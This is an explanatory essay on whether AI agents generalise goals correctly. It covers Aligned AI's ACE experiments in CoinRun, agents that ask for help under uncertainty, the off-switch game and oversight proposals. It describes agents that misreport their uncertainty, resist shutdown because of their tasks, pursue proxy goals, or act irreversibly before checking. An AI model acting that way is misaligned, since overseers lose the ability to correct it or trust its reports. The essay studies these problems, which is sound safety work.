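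### ACE plays CoinRun

Aligned AI turned the idea into a proprietary method called ACE, short for "algorithm for concept extrapolation". In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe testing it on the game. They trained an agent on ordinary levels, with the coin at the right-hand end. The agent then explored, without rewards, 50 levels with the coin in random places. It moved mainly right and saved what it saw in the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE compared these recordings with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

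The agent could then present a person with two pictures, one of a situation that scored highly under each candidate, and the person would choose the coin. After that, it trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with moved coins, using its own version of the chosen reward. A "prudent" version did without the human choice and maximised the average of the two candidates. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 new levels:

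| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random mixture of three rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42% |
| ACE agent after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

An agent that only moves right runs into the coin more than half the time, which left little room for the other agents to differ. The standard agent beat it by 3.63 points, a lead that may come entirely from avoiding monsters and pits. ACE's lead was 16.20 points, and its behaviour supports the view that it was aiming for the coin. In one level, for example, it went back for the coin, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall. There were so many test levels that random variation in which levels were chosen could explain only a fraction of a point, but a second training run might have produced somewhat different agents.

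The ACE agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. In some of those levels it may have died on the way to the coin, which would be a failure of skill rather than aim, but the overall score does not separate the two. The prudent version scored about 6.3 points higher than the standard agent, and the human choice added another 6.3, half of ACE's total improvement.

Kahn's 2023 Fortune article, *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it's achieved a major breakthrough*, made the method look more independent than it was. Kahn wrote that ACE forms two hypotheses about its objective and tests which one best accounts for the new data. In the experiment, though, the new levels contained no reward that could have shown which goal was intended, and a person chose it. Armstrong and colleagues expected a later version of ACE to choose the goal on its own. Kahn also called the 59% result the previous best,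 but it came from a standard agent that Armstrong's team had trained for comparison.

ACE's advantage over varied training is that nobody had to supply rewards for the new levels, but it did need to visit those levels first. Fifty trial runs are no problem in a game where a dead character starts again, but an agent will close a company's pension scheme only once. If ACE has to observe fifty closures to work out the intended goal, it will be too late to help with any of those fifty.

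Armstrong told Kahn that he had seen good progress with half as many examples, and that the company was aiming for "zero shot" learning, in which the AI works out the right objective the first time it encounters a new situation. For irreversible decisions, an agent would need at least this ability. It would have to notice the ambiguity before acting, because working out the goal from the results of a first attempt would be too late.

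Instead of relying on examples from the agent's own actions, a developer could supply recordings or simulations, provided that somebody had foreseen roughly what the new situation would look like. A more capable agent might not need those. Armstrong told AXRP that an AI's model of the world can serve the same purpose as unlabelled data. An agent with a good enough model could imagine a smiling face above the word "sad" without ever seeing one. In this respect the method could work better on highly capable AI than on current agents, though an experiment with 50 real levels does not test that.

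### Would it have saved the pedestrian in Arizona?

Kahn connected this research to a 2018 accident in which an Uber test car killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. In Kahn's account, Uber had trained its software only on pictures of pedestrians in crosswalks, so the software had learnt to identify crosswalks instead of people and failed to recognise a woman crossing elsewhere. According to Kahn, the software would have needed zero-shot learning to save her.

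The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report describes a different failure. The car's radar detected the woman, who was pushing a bicycle, 5.6 seconds before the crash. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, switching back and forth several times. Each time the label changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane, when she was walking across the car's path.

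The software assigned pedestrians an explicit goal, such as crossing the road, only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict that someone would cross elsewhere if it had continuously recognised them as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one. Kahn's version may be a garbled account of this rule, which affected how the software predicted people's paths, not whether it recognised them.

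According to the NTSB, the software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber wanted to avoid braking hard for false alarms. By then it could no longer prevent a collision, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the force of one. The human operator, whose job was to intervene, was streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

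A steadier concept of "pedestrian" would probably have helped, but Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history after relabelling it and to brake as hard as allowed even when the car could not avoid a crash. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the woman correctly and started braking more than four seconds before the original impact. If the company's estimate is right, ordinary engineering could have prevented the death. The goal was right, since Uber's engineers had designed the car to avoid whatever it predicted would be in its way, but the prediction was wrong. The crash is therefore poor evidence for the value of a method that works out goals.

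### What Aligned AI sells, and why

Aligned AI is a company because its founders wanted alignment methods to reach every developer. In *We're Aligned AI, AMA*, one of Armstrong's colleagues recalled asking him how alignment research would get into the AI that people build. Armstrong said that DeepMind, OpenAI and similar developers would put it in, and the colleague asked about everybody else. The company compared its future product to bridge-design software, which engineers would buy even without regulation because they do not want their bridges to fall down. It also hoped to attract talented people who would otherwise take well-paid jobs elsewhere and donate part of their earnings.

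Companies House, the official UK register, dates Aligned AI to December 2021 in its *Company Overview for ALIGNED AI LIMITED*. By September 2023 the company had raised $730,000 at a valuation of $24 million and applied for a patent on ACE, according to Kahn. Gorman thought ACE could be used in robots that have to handle unfamiliar cups in unfamiliar rooms, and to moderate online forums. In an announcement in Silicon Canals' *AI Alignment Lab Achieves Major Milestone in Step Towards Agentic AI*, the company also mentions an algorithm that ranks AI models by gender bias.

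Its later research includes a method for screening chatbot prompts, which *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (Armstrong, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) tested against jailbreaks that try many random variations of a request. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), written with academics, tested ACE on the hard case in which a misleading cue fits the training data perfectly. ACE matched or beat earlier methods there. This is better evidence than a result from a single video game, because it compares ACE with other methods built for the same problem. However, the test conditions still differ greatly from those a robot would face in an unfamiliar kitchen, and even more from those an agent would face running a company.

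Some evidence from outside the company suggests that models can learn a general resistance to misleading cues. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), researchers trained two models that handle both images and text on varying proportions of pictures with such cues. The more misleading pictures the training included, the better the models did on types of cue left out of training. But they did worse on ordinary pictures, possibly because the shortcuts that fail on misleading pictures are useful on most others. A customer with mostly ordinary pictures would see this as a worse product.

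### Why Armstrong puts this at the centre

Armstrong wrote in 2022 that he and his colleagues believe solving value extrapolation (concept extrapolation applied to goals and values) is "necessary and almost sufficient" for alignment. People want AI to bring about a safe and flourishing world, but nobody has defined "safe" or "flourishing" precisely enough to cover every future a powerful AI could create. So whatever else developers do, they will need those concepts to extend to situations no one has considered.

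The argument applies at any level of capability. In Armstrong's view, an AI becomes more capable largely by improving its model of the world, and each improvement can split a concept that used to be clear. The caption editor in the faces example is a small example of this. An AI that can redesign human bodies or minds would split concepts such as "healthy" and "consent", which people have rarely had to define precisely.

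Armstrong told AXRP that no theory shows that extrapolation must succeed or that it must fail. He takes some encouragement from history. The Americans who declared all men equal in 1776 did not intend votes for women, yet one can trace a fairly direct path from their principle to the suffragettes. He does not think that success with pictures is enough to show that a method will work on a superintelligence. He sees pictures as an easy place to develop a theory, which he would want to be solid before anyone relied on it for a powerful system.

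Armstrong's "almost sufficient" seems too strong. Successful extrapolation gives an agent a good description of what people want, but developers still have to make the agent act on it. Armstrong's case that extrapolation is necessary is more persuasive. A list of forbidden actions can replace a goal as long as someone can predict what might go wrong, but an owner can't do that for an agent that will run a business for years in changing conditions.

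### Who decides what belongs on the list?

ACE had two candidates in CoinRun, and a person could choose between them with a single answer. Real goals have far more candidates. Suppose n yes-or-no features always agreed in training. They can occur in 2ⁿ combinations, but training covered only two of these, all yes and all no. A candidate goal can reward or not reward each of the other 2ⁿ − 2 combinations, so there are 2 to the power of (2ⁿ − 2) candidates. Two features give 4. In the faces example, the AI might want pictures with a smile, pictures with a "happy" caption, pictures with both, or pictures with either. Three features give 64 candidates, and five give about a billion. With five features, a person could identify the intended goal by judging 30 combinations, but twenty features would require more than a million judgements.

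Armstrong agrees that the number of possible extrapolations is huge and always growing, but he argues that the number of useful ones is not. Physicists cannot track every atom in a room, but they can describe the air by its temperature and pressure, and he expects similar simplifications to work for values. The unlabelled data also removes candidates that differ only in situations the agent will never meet.

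Someone still has to decide which differences matter. Filan pointed out on the AXRP podcast that the length of the Bitcoin blockchain and whether people are conscious are both just features of the world. An agent can sensibly ignore the first, but ignoring the second could be catastrophic. Armstrong acknowledged that this distinction comes from human judgement, and he hoped to build it in through people's preferences about their own preferences. For example, most people would say, if asked, that they don't want their values to reverse when a blockchain grows. He also expected programmers to build in some of their own values without noticing, as they do when they write a filter that treats any list article as clickbait.

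This matters more for highly capable AI because Armstrong regards asking a person to choose as a stopgap for current systems. He thinks getting the right goal onto the list is harder, and that most of the problem is solved once an AI is undecided between happy people and videos of happy people. That may be true with two candidates, but including the right goal helps very little if the list has a billion.

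Some extrapolations have no right answer. Human rights have been fairly easy to extend partly because the line between humans and other animals is clear. Armstrong observed that people fight hardest over cases where the line is unclear, such as embryos, and that the concept would be harder to apply if Neanderthals had survived. An AI also cannot simply discard values that arose for practical reasons. Hospitality once made trade possible between people who did not trust each other, and people came to value it for its own sake. The agent that hoarded keys had also turned a means into an end, but few people would want an AI to treat hospitality as a similar error to be corrected.

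For these reasons, Armstrong describes the aim as an AI that constructs reasonable extensions of human values rather than one that discovers the true ones. This is more achievable but harder to test. In CoinRun, anyone can count how often the agent gets the coin. To score an extension of human rights to a new kind of mind, researchers would first have to agree on what counts as reasonable.

A commenter in the same discussion illustrated the worry with a story in which some very stupid humans train an AI in an empty room with a chessboard, by telling it which arrangements they like. Everyone is happy with the results, and then the AI leaves the room. The humans cannot review everything it sees or understand the concepts it forms, and they wrongly believe the training covered what is morally important. The commenter argued that no method of extrapolation could succeed, because the room contained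 no information about the rest of the world. He added that the problem is easy to miss with real training data, since people who can think of a gap will imagine they have already filled it.

Armstrong replied that value is fragile, meaning that a small omission can ruin the result, and that an AI that knows this will behave much more cautiously, which changes how extrapolation proceeds. The commenter asked what such an AI would do. It could pursue the values it knows and risk damaging the others, or it could wait, but there might always be another value it had missed.

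The reply works if some actions, such as small and easily reversed ones, are safe whatever people turn out to value. The AI can then confine itself to those while it learns. For a robotaxi, pulling over is such an action, at least in light traffic. But outside the chess room, the AI may not know which actions are small. If it has learnt only about chessboards, it could drain a lake to get at the timber on the bottom and regard this as a minor change, because none of its candidate goals involves lakes.

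### Do capabilities travel further than goals?

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued that AI may take a "sharp left turn". As Armstrong summarised the claim for AXRP, capabilities will at some point become much easier to generalise than goals and values. An AI could then become competent in many new domains while its goals stayed tied to the old ones, and alignment methods that had worked would stop working.

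A plausible reason for such an asymmetry is that an agent gets evidence against its mistaken beliefs when its actions fail, but gets no similar evidence against a mistaken goal. If an agent misunderstands how bridges carry weight, its bridges fall down, and what it learns from this is true of bridges everywhere. When the CoinRun agent reaches the right-hand wall, however, it has done what it learnt to do, and it gets no sign that anything is wrong unless a person provides one.

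Langosco and colleagues make a related comparison with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes. Humans ended up caring more about things like food and love than about having as many descendants as possible. Their skills have since taken them to every continent and into space, but contraception lets them satisfy some of those wants without having children.

The comparison has limits, because developers can examine an agent's goals and retrain it, which evolution could not do with people. In CoinRun, moving the coin in a small number of training levels corrected most of the fault. If capabilities improve gradually, developers may notice many such faults while they are still small, as Shah and other optimists expect. This reply is weaker if capabilities jump, because an agent might then enter domains its developers do not understand before they can correct its goal. CoinRun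 cannot settle which will happen, because its agent never became more capable during the test. The agent's skills carried over to the new levels and its goal did not, so the result supports the asymmetry but is not evidence about a sudden turn.

Armstrong's own response links the two kinds of generalisation. If an AI extends its goals every time its model of the world improves, whatever makes it more capable also prompts it to reconsider what it should be doing. He also suspects that a good model of the world makes the intended goal fairly easy to find. For an AI trained on videos of happy people, the goal that best fits the data is "more such videos", but "actual happy people" is a much more natural second guess than share prices or the moons of Jupiter. He called this a strong belief that he had not proved.

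Language models make this belief more plausible than it was for agents trained only on pixels. The CoinRun agent's training never exposed it to the idea that someone might want a coin. A language model is trained on a huge amount of text about what people want and how instructions go wrong, so it can very likely represent the intended goal. However, Soares's argument does not depend on the AI misunderstanding people. An AI might be able to describe the intended goal perfectly and still pursue a different goal that its training happened to reward.

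Researchers could test the claim on language-model agents by giving models of increasing capability the same training, in which two goals never conflict. They would then give the agents unfamiliar tasks where the goals conflict, and score each agent's skill separately from which goal it pursues. If skill rose with capability while the share of agents pursuing the intended goal stayed flat or fell, that would be evidence for Soares's view. If both rose, Armstrong's hope would look much better founded.

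## Does stopping or asking for help still work when the agent knows more than its supervisor?

An agent that cannot work out the intended goal may still be able to notice that it doesn't know, and then stop or ask someone. This looks much easier than correctly applying concepts like "healthy" or "consent" to a situation nobody has considered. But it usually relies on a supervisor who knows better than the agent, and highly capable AI will often have no such supervisor.

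### Noticing the problem, then acting cautiously

Benjamin Plaut, a researcher at UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, has built a research agenda on agents that act cautiously in unfamiliar situations. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* gives the example of a robot that learnt to make coffee on a counter that held only mugs and ingredients. One day there is also a vase, and the robot's training doesn't settle whether breaking it would be good, bad or neutral. Plaut would have the robot detect that the situation is unfamiliar, then ask for help, do nothing or take some other safe fallback action.

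Detecting unfamiliar inputs can be surprisingly hard. Plaut and his co-authors returned to CoinRun, the game in which the agent runs past the coin, and let the agent hand over the rest of a level to a mentor that played correctly. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar inputs did no better than choosing at random the levels in which to ask for help. Under one of the two best rules, the agent asked for help when it gave a low probability to its preferred action. Under the other, it asked at random, with the same small probability at every time step. Asking at random worked because an agent that has missed the coin is still playing, and so has more chances to ask. It would not help if reaching the wrong goal did damage, since the agent would often get there before asking.

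Results from language models are more encouraging. Plaut and colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability that each model assigned to its answer. Models tuned for chat were poorly calibrated, so answers they gave a 90% probability were not right 90% of the time, and more capable chat models were no better calibrated. But answers with higher probabilities were more often correct, and this link was stronger in more capable models. If a model always assigned 90% to its right answers and 80% to its wrong ones, it would be poorly calibrated, but a threshold of 85% would still catch every mistake. Greater capability may therefore make these probabilities more useful for detecting mistakes, though developers still have to find the right threshold from data.

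Letting an agent stop can also leave it almost as helpful. In another experiment, 12 models attempted 144 simulated tasks that required tools, and a language model scored each run from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Adding instructions on when to quit raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. Merely mentioning that the agent could quit raised safety by 0.17. Plaut acknowledges that the experiment does not separate the effect of quitting from the effect of mentioning danger in the prompt.

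### How sure should the agent be before it acts?

Suppose a harmful action loses 1,000 units of value, asking first loses 1, and the answer always prevents the harm. If the chance of harm is p, acting without asking has an expected loss of 1,000p. The agent should ask when this exceeds 1, which means when p is above 0.1%.

The table shows the expected loss from each decision when the agent's estimate of p is accurate, ten times too low, or ten times too high.

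| True chance of harm | Accurate estimate | Ten times too low | Ten times too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% | Acts: 0.05 | Acts: 0.05 | Acts: 0.05 |
| 0.05% | Acts: 0.5 | Acts: 0.5 | Asks: 1 |
| 0.5% | Asks: 1 | Acts: 5 | Asks: 1 |
| 5% | Asks: 1 | Asks: 1 | Asks: 1 |

An agent that underestimates risk tenfold does not ask until the true risk reaches 1%, when the expected loss from acting is 10. One that overestimates risk tenfold wastes at most 0.9 per decision. Overconfidence is therefore the worse error, but excessive caution soon overwhelms the supervisors. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and flags 1% of them, answering its 10,000 questions at two minutes each would take about 42 people a full eight-hour day. If the 990,000 decisions it doesn't flag carry an average risk of one in 100,000, about ten will still cause harm each day.

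If the worst outcome is a loss of a million instead of a thousand, the threshold falls to one in a million. The agent then needs to distinguish two tiny probabilities, and both it and its developer may lack the relevant experience to judge them.

Language models already behave as if they had such thresholds, but their developers may not know what the thresholds are. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) reports that the implied threshold differed by 25 percentage points between two sizes of Qwen3.5 model, and by 38 points between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini. Models also misjudged their own accuracy, sometimes in opposite directions for a larger and a smaller model in the same family. A company that upgrades its agent would have to measure the threshold again.

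### A robot that asks which bowl

Designers can set a threshold without trusting the model's probabilities by calibrating the threshold on examples with known answers. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) did this for household robots in *Robots That Ask For Help*, using a method called KnowNo. When someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there are two bowls, a language model lists up to four possible next steps, plus "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. KnowNo removes the options whose probability is below the threshold. If one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks the person to choose.

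To decide what counts as unlikely, the researchers collect about 400 scenarios and label the right option in each. Suppose they want the right option to survive in 85% of new cases. They look for the highest cut-off that would have kept it in about 85% of the labelled scenarios (341 of the 400, with the standard correction for sample size). Suppose this is 0.2. If the model now gives 0.55 to the plastic bowl and 0.35 to the metal one, both stay on the list and the robot asks. Formally, if C(x) is the remaining list in situation x and y is the right option,

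P(y is in C(x)) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the failure rate that the user accepts, here 15%. If the person always chooses correctly and the robot can carry out the step, the robot succeeds at least that often. For a task with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on whole sequences, using the lowest probability that the right option received at any step.

In one test of KnowNo, a robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's preferences, but it had been told only some of them. The robot completed 74% of the tasks, against a target of 75%, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials. A simpler method needed help at 72% of the steps to reach about the same success rate. When the researchers used a weaker language model in a kitchen task, KnowNo still met its target for choosing the right plan, by asking for help in 86% of cases instead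 of 67%.

The guarantee holds however poor the model's probabilities are, but only for new scenarios drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones. It therefore covers ambiguity in familiar situations better than it covers unfamiliar ones. In a kitchen unlike any in the calibration set, the model might assign a probability of 0.97 to a dangerous step, and the robot would take it without asking.

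Later work has tried to reduce the number of questions. *CoFineLLM* (2025) fine-tunes the language model so that planners of this kind need less help. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues train a component to predict how far a robot's next movement will differ from an expert's. If the predicted difference is above a threshold, the expert takes over for that step. They try many thresholds on separate calibration tasks, discard those whose low failure rates could easily be luck, and keep the one that needs the expert least.

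This method, R2-VLA, reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 simulated settings. With one of the three robot models, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%, with the expert making 49% of the decisions. Handing over the same share of decisions at random achieved only 65.5%, so most of the gain came from choosing when to hand over. However, the "expert" was another trained program, and making half the decisions would be a lot of work for a person. The robot can also store and reuse the expert's corrections, which reduced the need for help, but each update changes its behaviour and requires recalibration. A general agent that learnt continuously would have to keep recalibrating with new examples of the situations it faced.

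### What a theorem can promise

Calibration accepts a fixed rate of failure, which is no good if a single failure is irreparable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that must learn while a catastrophe is possible at every step. At step t it sees a situation x_t and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it the action that the mentor would take. Let μ_t be the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The chance of surviving all T steps is the product of these numbers, and the agent's regret is

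R_T = (product of μ_t if the mentor acts) − (product of μ_t if the agent acts).

In real life one sees only whether a disaster happened, so the agent never observes μ_t and has to learn entirely from the mentor. Plaut and colleagues want both the expected regret and the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero as T grows.

To make this possible, they assume "local generalisation": what the mentor does in a similar situation is almost as safe here. If x and x′ are two situations and m(x) is the mentor's action in x, then

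|μ_t(x, m(x)) − μ_t(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

for some constant L. Even this is not enough in general. The mentor's policy could have a separate rule for each of a huge number of small regions, so that a question about one reveals nothing about the next. An agent that asks ever more rarely then has to guess in most regions, and in the worst case its regret approaches 1. This means it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided.

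The main theorem covers mentors whose policies are simple enough that ordinary learning methods could learn them if no catastrophe were possible. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm for this case whose regret and rate of asking for help both approach zero. The agent mostly follows the candidate policies that have best agreed with the mentor, and it asks some questions at random to keep checking them. It also asks whenever the action it is about to take has no precedent in a similar enough situation.

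The bounds are much less reassuring for a general agent. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, the bound on the rate of asking shrinks roughly like T^(−1/(4n+2)). To cut that bound to a tenth, the agent has to run a million times as long if n = 1 and 10⁴² times as long if n = 10. These are worst-case figures, and a good description of the situation may need few numbers, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a company's agent would become self-sufficient in any useful time. Local generalisation can also fail, because a bank transfer to a thief may differ from a legitimate one by a single digit in the account number.

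A follow-up, *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025), extended the result to agents that must also earn high rewards. It illustrates why a mentor matters with a choice between two untried actions, one leading to permanent heaven and the other to permanent hell. An agent cannot safely learn which is which by trial and error. Earlier, in *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) had trained simulated robots to detect and avoid irreversible states, such as having pushed an object off a table, and to call for help if they entered one, which works if a person can put the object back.

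Both of Plaut's results compare the agent with its mentor. A mentor who made every decision and had a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, and an agent with no regret would do just as badly. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that it may be better not to use the agent when no almost perfectly safe mentor exists.

### Do today's agents ask when they should?

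An agent can benefit from a mentor only if it asks for help. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) hid three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. One task was to count "quick" pit stops, with no definition of "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who gave a missing fact only in reply to a relevant question. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved within three attempts.

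| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, must ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

An agent has to uncover every hidden fact to pass, so one with an 80% chance of noticing each gap, independently of the others, would complete only about 41% of the tasks with four gaps. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved only 61% of the gaps in the database tasks, and the two GPT models resolved between 14% and 27% across both kinds of task. Most gaps became apparent only during the work, so a developer can't solve the problem by making the agent ask all its questions at the start. But training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for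 asking relevant questions, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents also know when to hold back. It used 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one version and refuse or ask in the other. An agent had to get both versions right to score, so always acting or always refusing would score zero, and choosing at random would score at most 25%. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%. The ability to hold back was largely independent of skill at the tasks, which is evidence against the hope that it will come automatically with greater capability.

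Some agents recognised the problem too late. An agent asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one might cancel first, find that it couldn't rebook, and only then report the difficulty to a traveller who now had no flight. If it had checked for seats first, the traveller would still have had the original booking. A more capable planner could be better at finding such reversible first steps, but it would also need to recognise that it should stop and check before cancelling.

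An agent's stated confidence is a weak trigger for such checks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all the steps could also hide overconfidence late in a task. Even good calibration at each step would not show how likely the whole task is to succeed. Suppose an agent is 99% sure of each of 50 steps and is right 99% of the time. The whole task succeeds about 61% of the time if its mistakes are independent, but 99% of the time if they all fall in the same 1% of runs. Some agents also fail without having any doubt to report, like those in AgentPerturb that rarely questioned altered inputs.

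Developers have released stronger models since these tests, and the training result suggests that models can quickly get better at asking for help if developers work on it. But the simulated colleague in *HiL-Bench* always had the missing fact, and the person in the kitchen always knew which bowl was right. Better scores on such tests would not show that asking helps when the supervisor doesn't understand the problem well enough to answer.

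### When the answer is worse than the agent's guess

The earlier threshold holds only if an answer always prevents harm. Suppose a chance q of harm remains after the supervisor answers. With the same costs, the agent should ask only if 1,000p > 1 + 1,000q, so p must exceed q by more than 0.1 percentage points. If supervisors get 2% of these cases disastrously wrong, an agent should ask only when its own risk is above 2.1%. A very capable agent would seldom be that unsure about a technical matter, so under this rule it would almost stop asking. That is right if the agent estimates its own risk accurately, but otherwise the rule removes a check that might have exposed the error.

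Even when the agent knows more, the supervisor is still the best authority on questions about what people want, as long as the agent can explain the choice in terms the supervisor understands. A founder may be unable to judge a patent strategy for a new kind of drug, but she can say whether she would sell the company to a rival that would close the laboratory. However, the agent decides how to explain the choice, and a supervisor who can't follow the details will tend to approve whatever option the agent presents most favourably.

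The supervisor also doesn't have to outperform the agent. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues describe a 2019 result by Kosoy in which the agent can eventually do better than its supervisor, if the supervisor takes only safe actions and has some chance of taking the best one. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and of hypotheses about the world. The result suggests that a less capable but reliable supervisor could be enough, but a person who doesn't understand an action may not know whether it is safe.

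Asking for help also works only if there is time for an answer. An agent that defends a computer network against another AI may have less than a second to respond, while a person needs minutes to read the question. If the agent waits, the attack continues, so the developer has to choose a default in advance. Plaut and Liaw have proved that an agent can learn without a mentor by acting only in fairly familiar situations and gradually widening that range. In their model, abstaining always has a value of zero, and the results of acting do not suddenly become much worse as situations become less familiar.

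Real defaults are rarely so neutral. Robotaxis that stopped have blocked ambulances, for example. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots*, point out that turning off a building's electricity is safe only during scheduled maintenance, and that nobody can list all such common-sense constraints. As an agent is given more work, more people depend on it continuing. A hospital could keep staff who can take over scheduling when the agent stops, but it would have to pay for skills it rarely uses.

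### Why would an agent let someone switch it off?

All of this assumes that the agent reports its uncertainty honestly and does not resist being stopped. Plaut concedes that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He intends the approach as part of training, not as a way to catch such an agent afterwards. He wants to produce an agent that is unsure of its true objective and therefore has a reason to ask.

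A simple model, usually known as the off-switch game, makes this argument precise. An agent is considering an action whose value to a person is u. The agent wants what the person wants, but only the person knows u. If the agent acts without asking, it expects E[u]. If it switches itself off, it gets 0. If it lets the person decide, the person allows the action when u is positive and stops it otherwise, so the agent expects E[max(u, 0)], which is never less than either alternative. For example, suppose u is 10 with a probability of 90% and −20 otherwise. Acting is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average and deferring is worth 9, so the agent gains 2 on average by leaving the off switch alone.

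The gain from deferring depends on how uncertain the agent is. At 99.9% confidence, deferring is worth only 0.02 more than acting, so asking is no longer worthwhile even if it reduces the payoff by only 1. The standard objection, sometimes called the problem of fully updated deference, is that once an agent has learnt all it can about what people want, it has no further reason to let them overrule it. That would be harmless if it had learnt correctly, but if the intended goal was never among those it considered, as in the cases that worried Armstrong's critics, more evidence may only make it confident in a wrong one.

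People also make mistakes. Suppose the person in the example misjudges 20% of good actions and 20% of bad ones. Deferring is then worth 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 2 = 6.8, which is less than the 7 from acting alone. An agent that knows more than its supervisor can therefore lose its reason to defer while it is still uncertain, and this happens sooner as the gap in knowledge grows. One possible reply is that the agent should also doubt its own estimate of the person's mistakes. That restores some caution, but how much depends on the agent's starting assumptions, which someone has to set correctly.

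A more basic objection is that the argument applies only to an agent that already cares about u. The CoinRun agent's training did not make it unsure about its goal or give it a reason to consult anyone. For an agent with a fixed goal, being switched off is usually just an obstacle. Sinha and colleagues note that even an agent with benign goals has an incentive to stay on, since it can't finish its task otherwise. The deference argument is a good reason to try to build agents that are uncertain about their goals, but it isn't evidence that current training produces them.

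### Better help for the supervisor

Other AI systems might relax those limits that come from the supervisor's speed and knowledge. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause various kinds of harm, and block it if the estimate was above a threshold set by people. It could check far more actions than people can, and a supervisor could ask it to justify each step of its reasoning. It would also replace the agent's own report of its uncertainty with an independent estimate, so the agent would gain less by hiding its doubts.

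The proposal is a research plan, and it depends on keeping a very capable predictor free of goals. Like the agent's estimates, the predictor's would have to be accurate at tiny probabilities in unfamiliar situations. Plaut's objection to using one AI system to supervise another also applies, since the supervising system may itself generalise badly. Blocking an action would still require a harmless alternative. People would also still have to decide what counts as harm. A good explanation could help them decide, but an honest one might sometimes have to include the fact that they have no settled view.

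## Can specifications and test records show that a highly capable agent is safe?

If people cannot judge an agent's decisions as it makes them, its developer needs to know before release that the decisions will be acceptable. Makers of aircraft and bridges have long had ways to establish before use that their products will perform acceptably, and some people in AI think the same methods would work for AI.

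Joshua Achiam, later OpenAI's head of mission alignment, argued on Twitter in 2021 that if AI developers adopted the safety practices of other engineering professions, "we'll get there". He counted himself among those who worry about extinction from AI, but he thought most of the others had rejected these practices wholesale, which he called one of the dumbest mistakes a group of otherwise very smart people had ever made. In 2022 he said the most important missing piece was a written specification. He pictured hundreds of pages that set out, for various applications, how a system should behave and how much error is acceptable.

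Steven Byrnes replied in 2026. He is the AI safety researcher and former physicist who compared a car's record on a dry indoor track with its chances in cold rain. Until 2021 he worked at an engineering firm where colleagues built guidance systems for submarine-launched missiles and a sensor package for the sun's corona. He did not work on those projects and does not call himself an expert, but he saw how his colleagues approached them.

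### What engineers know before launch

Byrnes describes four things such engineers have before they rely on a device. The table compares them with the case of the agent that founds and runs a company.

| What the engineers have | Sensor on a space probe | Agent that runs a company |
|---|---|---|
| A known function | Report a quantity every few milliseconds, within set limits on noise and drift | Nobody can say what the right decision will be on a given day |
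| A known environment | Stated ranges of heat, radiation and vibration | Markets, technologies and rivals that may not exist yet |
| A model of how the device works | Predicts performance from the properties of the parts | No theory predicts its decisions from its training |
| Tests compared with that model | Measurements that should match the predictions | Many measurements, few predictions from theory |

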